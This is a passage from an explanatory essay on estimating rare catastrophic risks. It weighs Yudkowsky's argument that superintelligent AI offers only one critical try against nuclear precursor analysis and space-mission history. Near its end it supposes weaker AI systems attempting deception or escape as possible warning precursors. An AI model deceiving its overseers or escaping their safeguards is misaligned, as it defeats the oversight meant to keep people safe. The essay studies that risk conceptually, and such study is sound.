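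The space missions show that engineers who understand the physics can still miss a cause of failure that appears only in flight, but they don't show that first attempts usually fail. Viking 1 itself landed safely in 1976, on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and worked for six years. Yudkowsky also cites the fall of France in 1940, when German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where French defences were weaker. France had only one chance to get its defences right, but Germany was also relying on a single bold attack, which succeeded.

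Engineers could test much of Viking in advance because they understood the conditions it would meet. Nobody has a comparable theory for using tests on a weaker AI system to predict how a much more capable one will behave. This supports Yudkowsky's warning against assuming that lessons will carry over, but it doesn't establish that they won't. Evidence that corrections made in weak systems keep working in much stronger ones would strengthen his critics' case. Even then, each new generation of AI might bring another critical try, and lasting survival would require the risks to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

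### Measuring how close an accident came

Some fields estimate rare dangers without waiting for a disaster. Astronomers can search for large asteroids and count them while they are still in orbit, and Ćirković and colleagues note that these searches now matter more for estimating the danger than counting and dating craters. Nuclear engineers can't observe meltdowns in advance, so they study *precursors*, events that removed some of the safeguards against a meltdown. The American nuclear regulator has had a programme to study them since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

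The analysts begin with a model of the chains of events that could damage a reactor's core. They go through reports of faults at real plants. For each fault, they set the chance of failure at 100% for whatever broke and use normal failure rates for the safeguards that were still available. Adding up the probabilities of the chains that end in core damage gives the probability that the fault would have become an accident. In the earlier example of a plant with three safeguards, losing one raised this probability to 1 in 10,000.

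To estimate the yearly risk, analysts add up these probabilities for all the events and divide by the years of operation. Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, but has had 20 events with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and two with a 1 in 50 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.06, so the estimated risk is 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year. From the absence of accidents alone, analysts could rule out only a risk above about 3 in 1,000, which is 50 times as high.

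In 1982 J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka published the first large study of this kind. They examined about 19,400 reports from American reactors between 1969 and 1979, found 169 significant precursors and estimated the risk of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. A 1975 study based on engineering models had put the risk of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000. The regulator later adopted 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark for core damage. It can compare plants with that figure and require changes without waiting for a meltdown.

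The method assumes that analysts have thought of all the important chains of events and that plants report their faults. It also requires realistic failure rates for the remaining safeguards, including the chance that they fail together. Suppose one of the plant's three safeguards has failed and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood will disable the other two. The risk of an accident is then about 11 times what analysts would calculate by treating the two as independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors.

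Precursor analysis therefore suits a terminal failure only if people understand the steps between a lesser event and the final one. Engineers know how often a pump fails to start because they have started such pumps thousands of times. Nobody has similar figures for a safeguard against a superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker systems would not supply them. His critics could use the method if attempts at deception or escape by weaker systems turned out to be precursors, and if the odds that the remaining safeguards would hold were known.

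Somebody must also act on the precursors. In 1983 engineers testing a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants with the same type of reactor about the problem, but did not change the rods. Three years later the same effect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.
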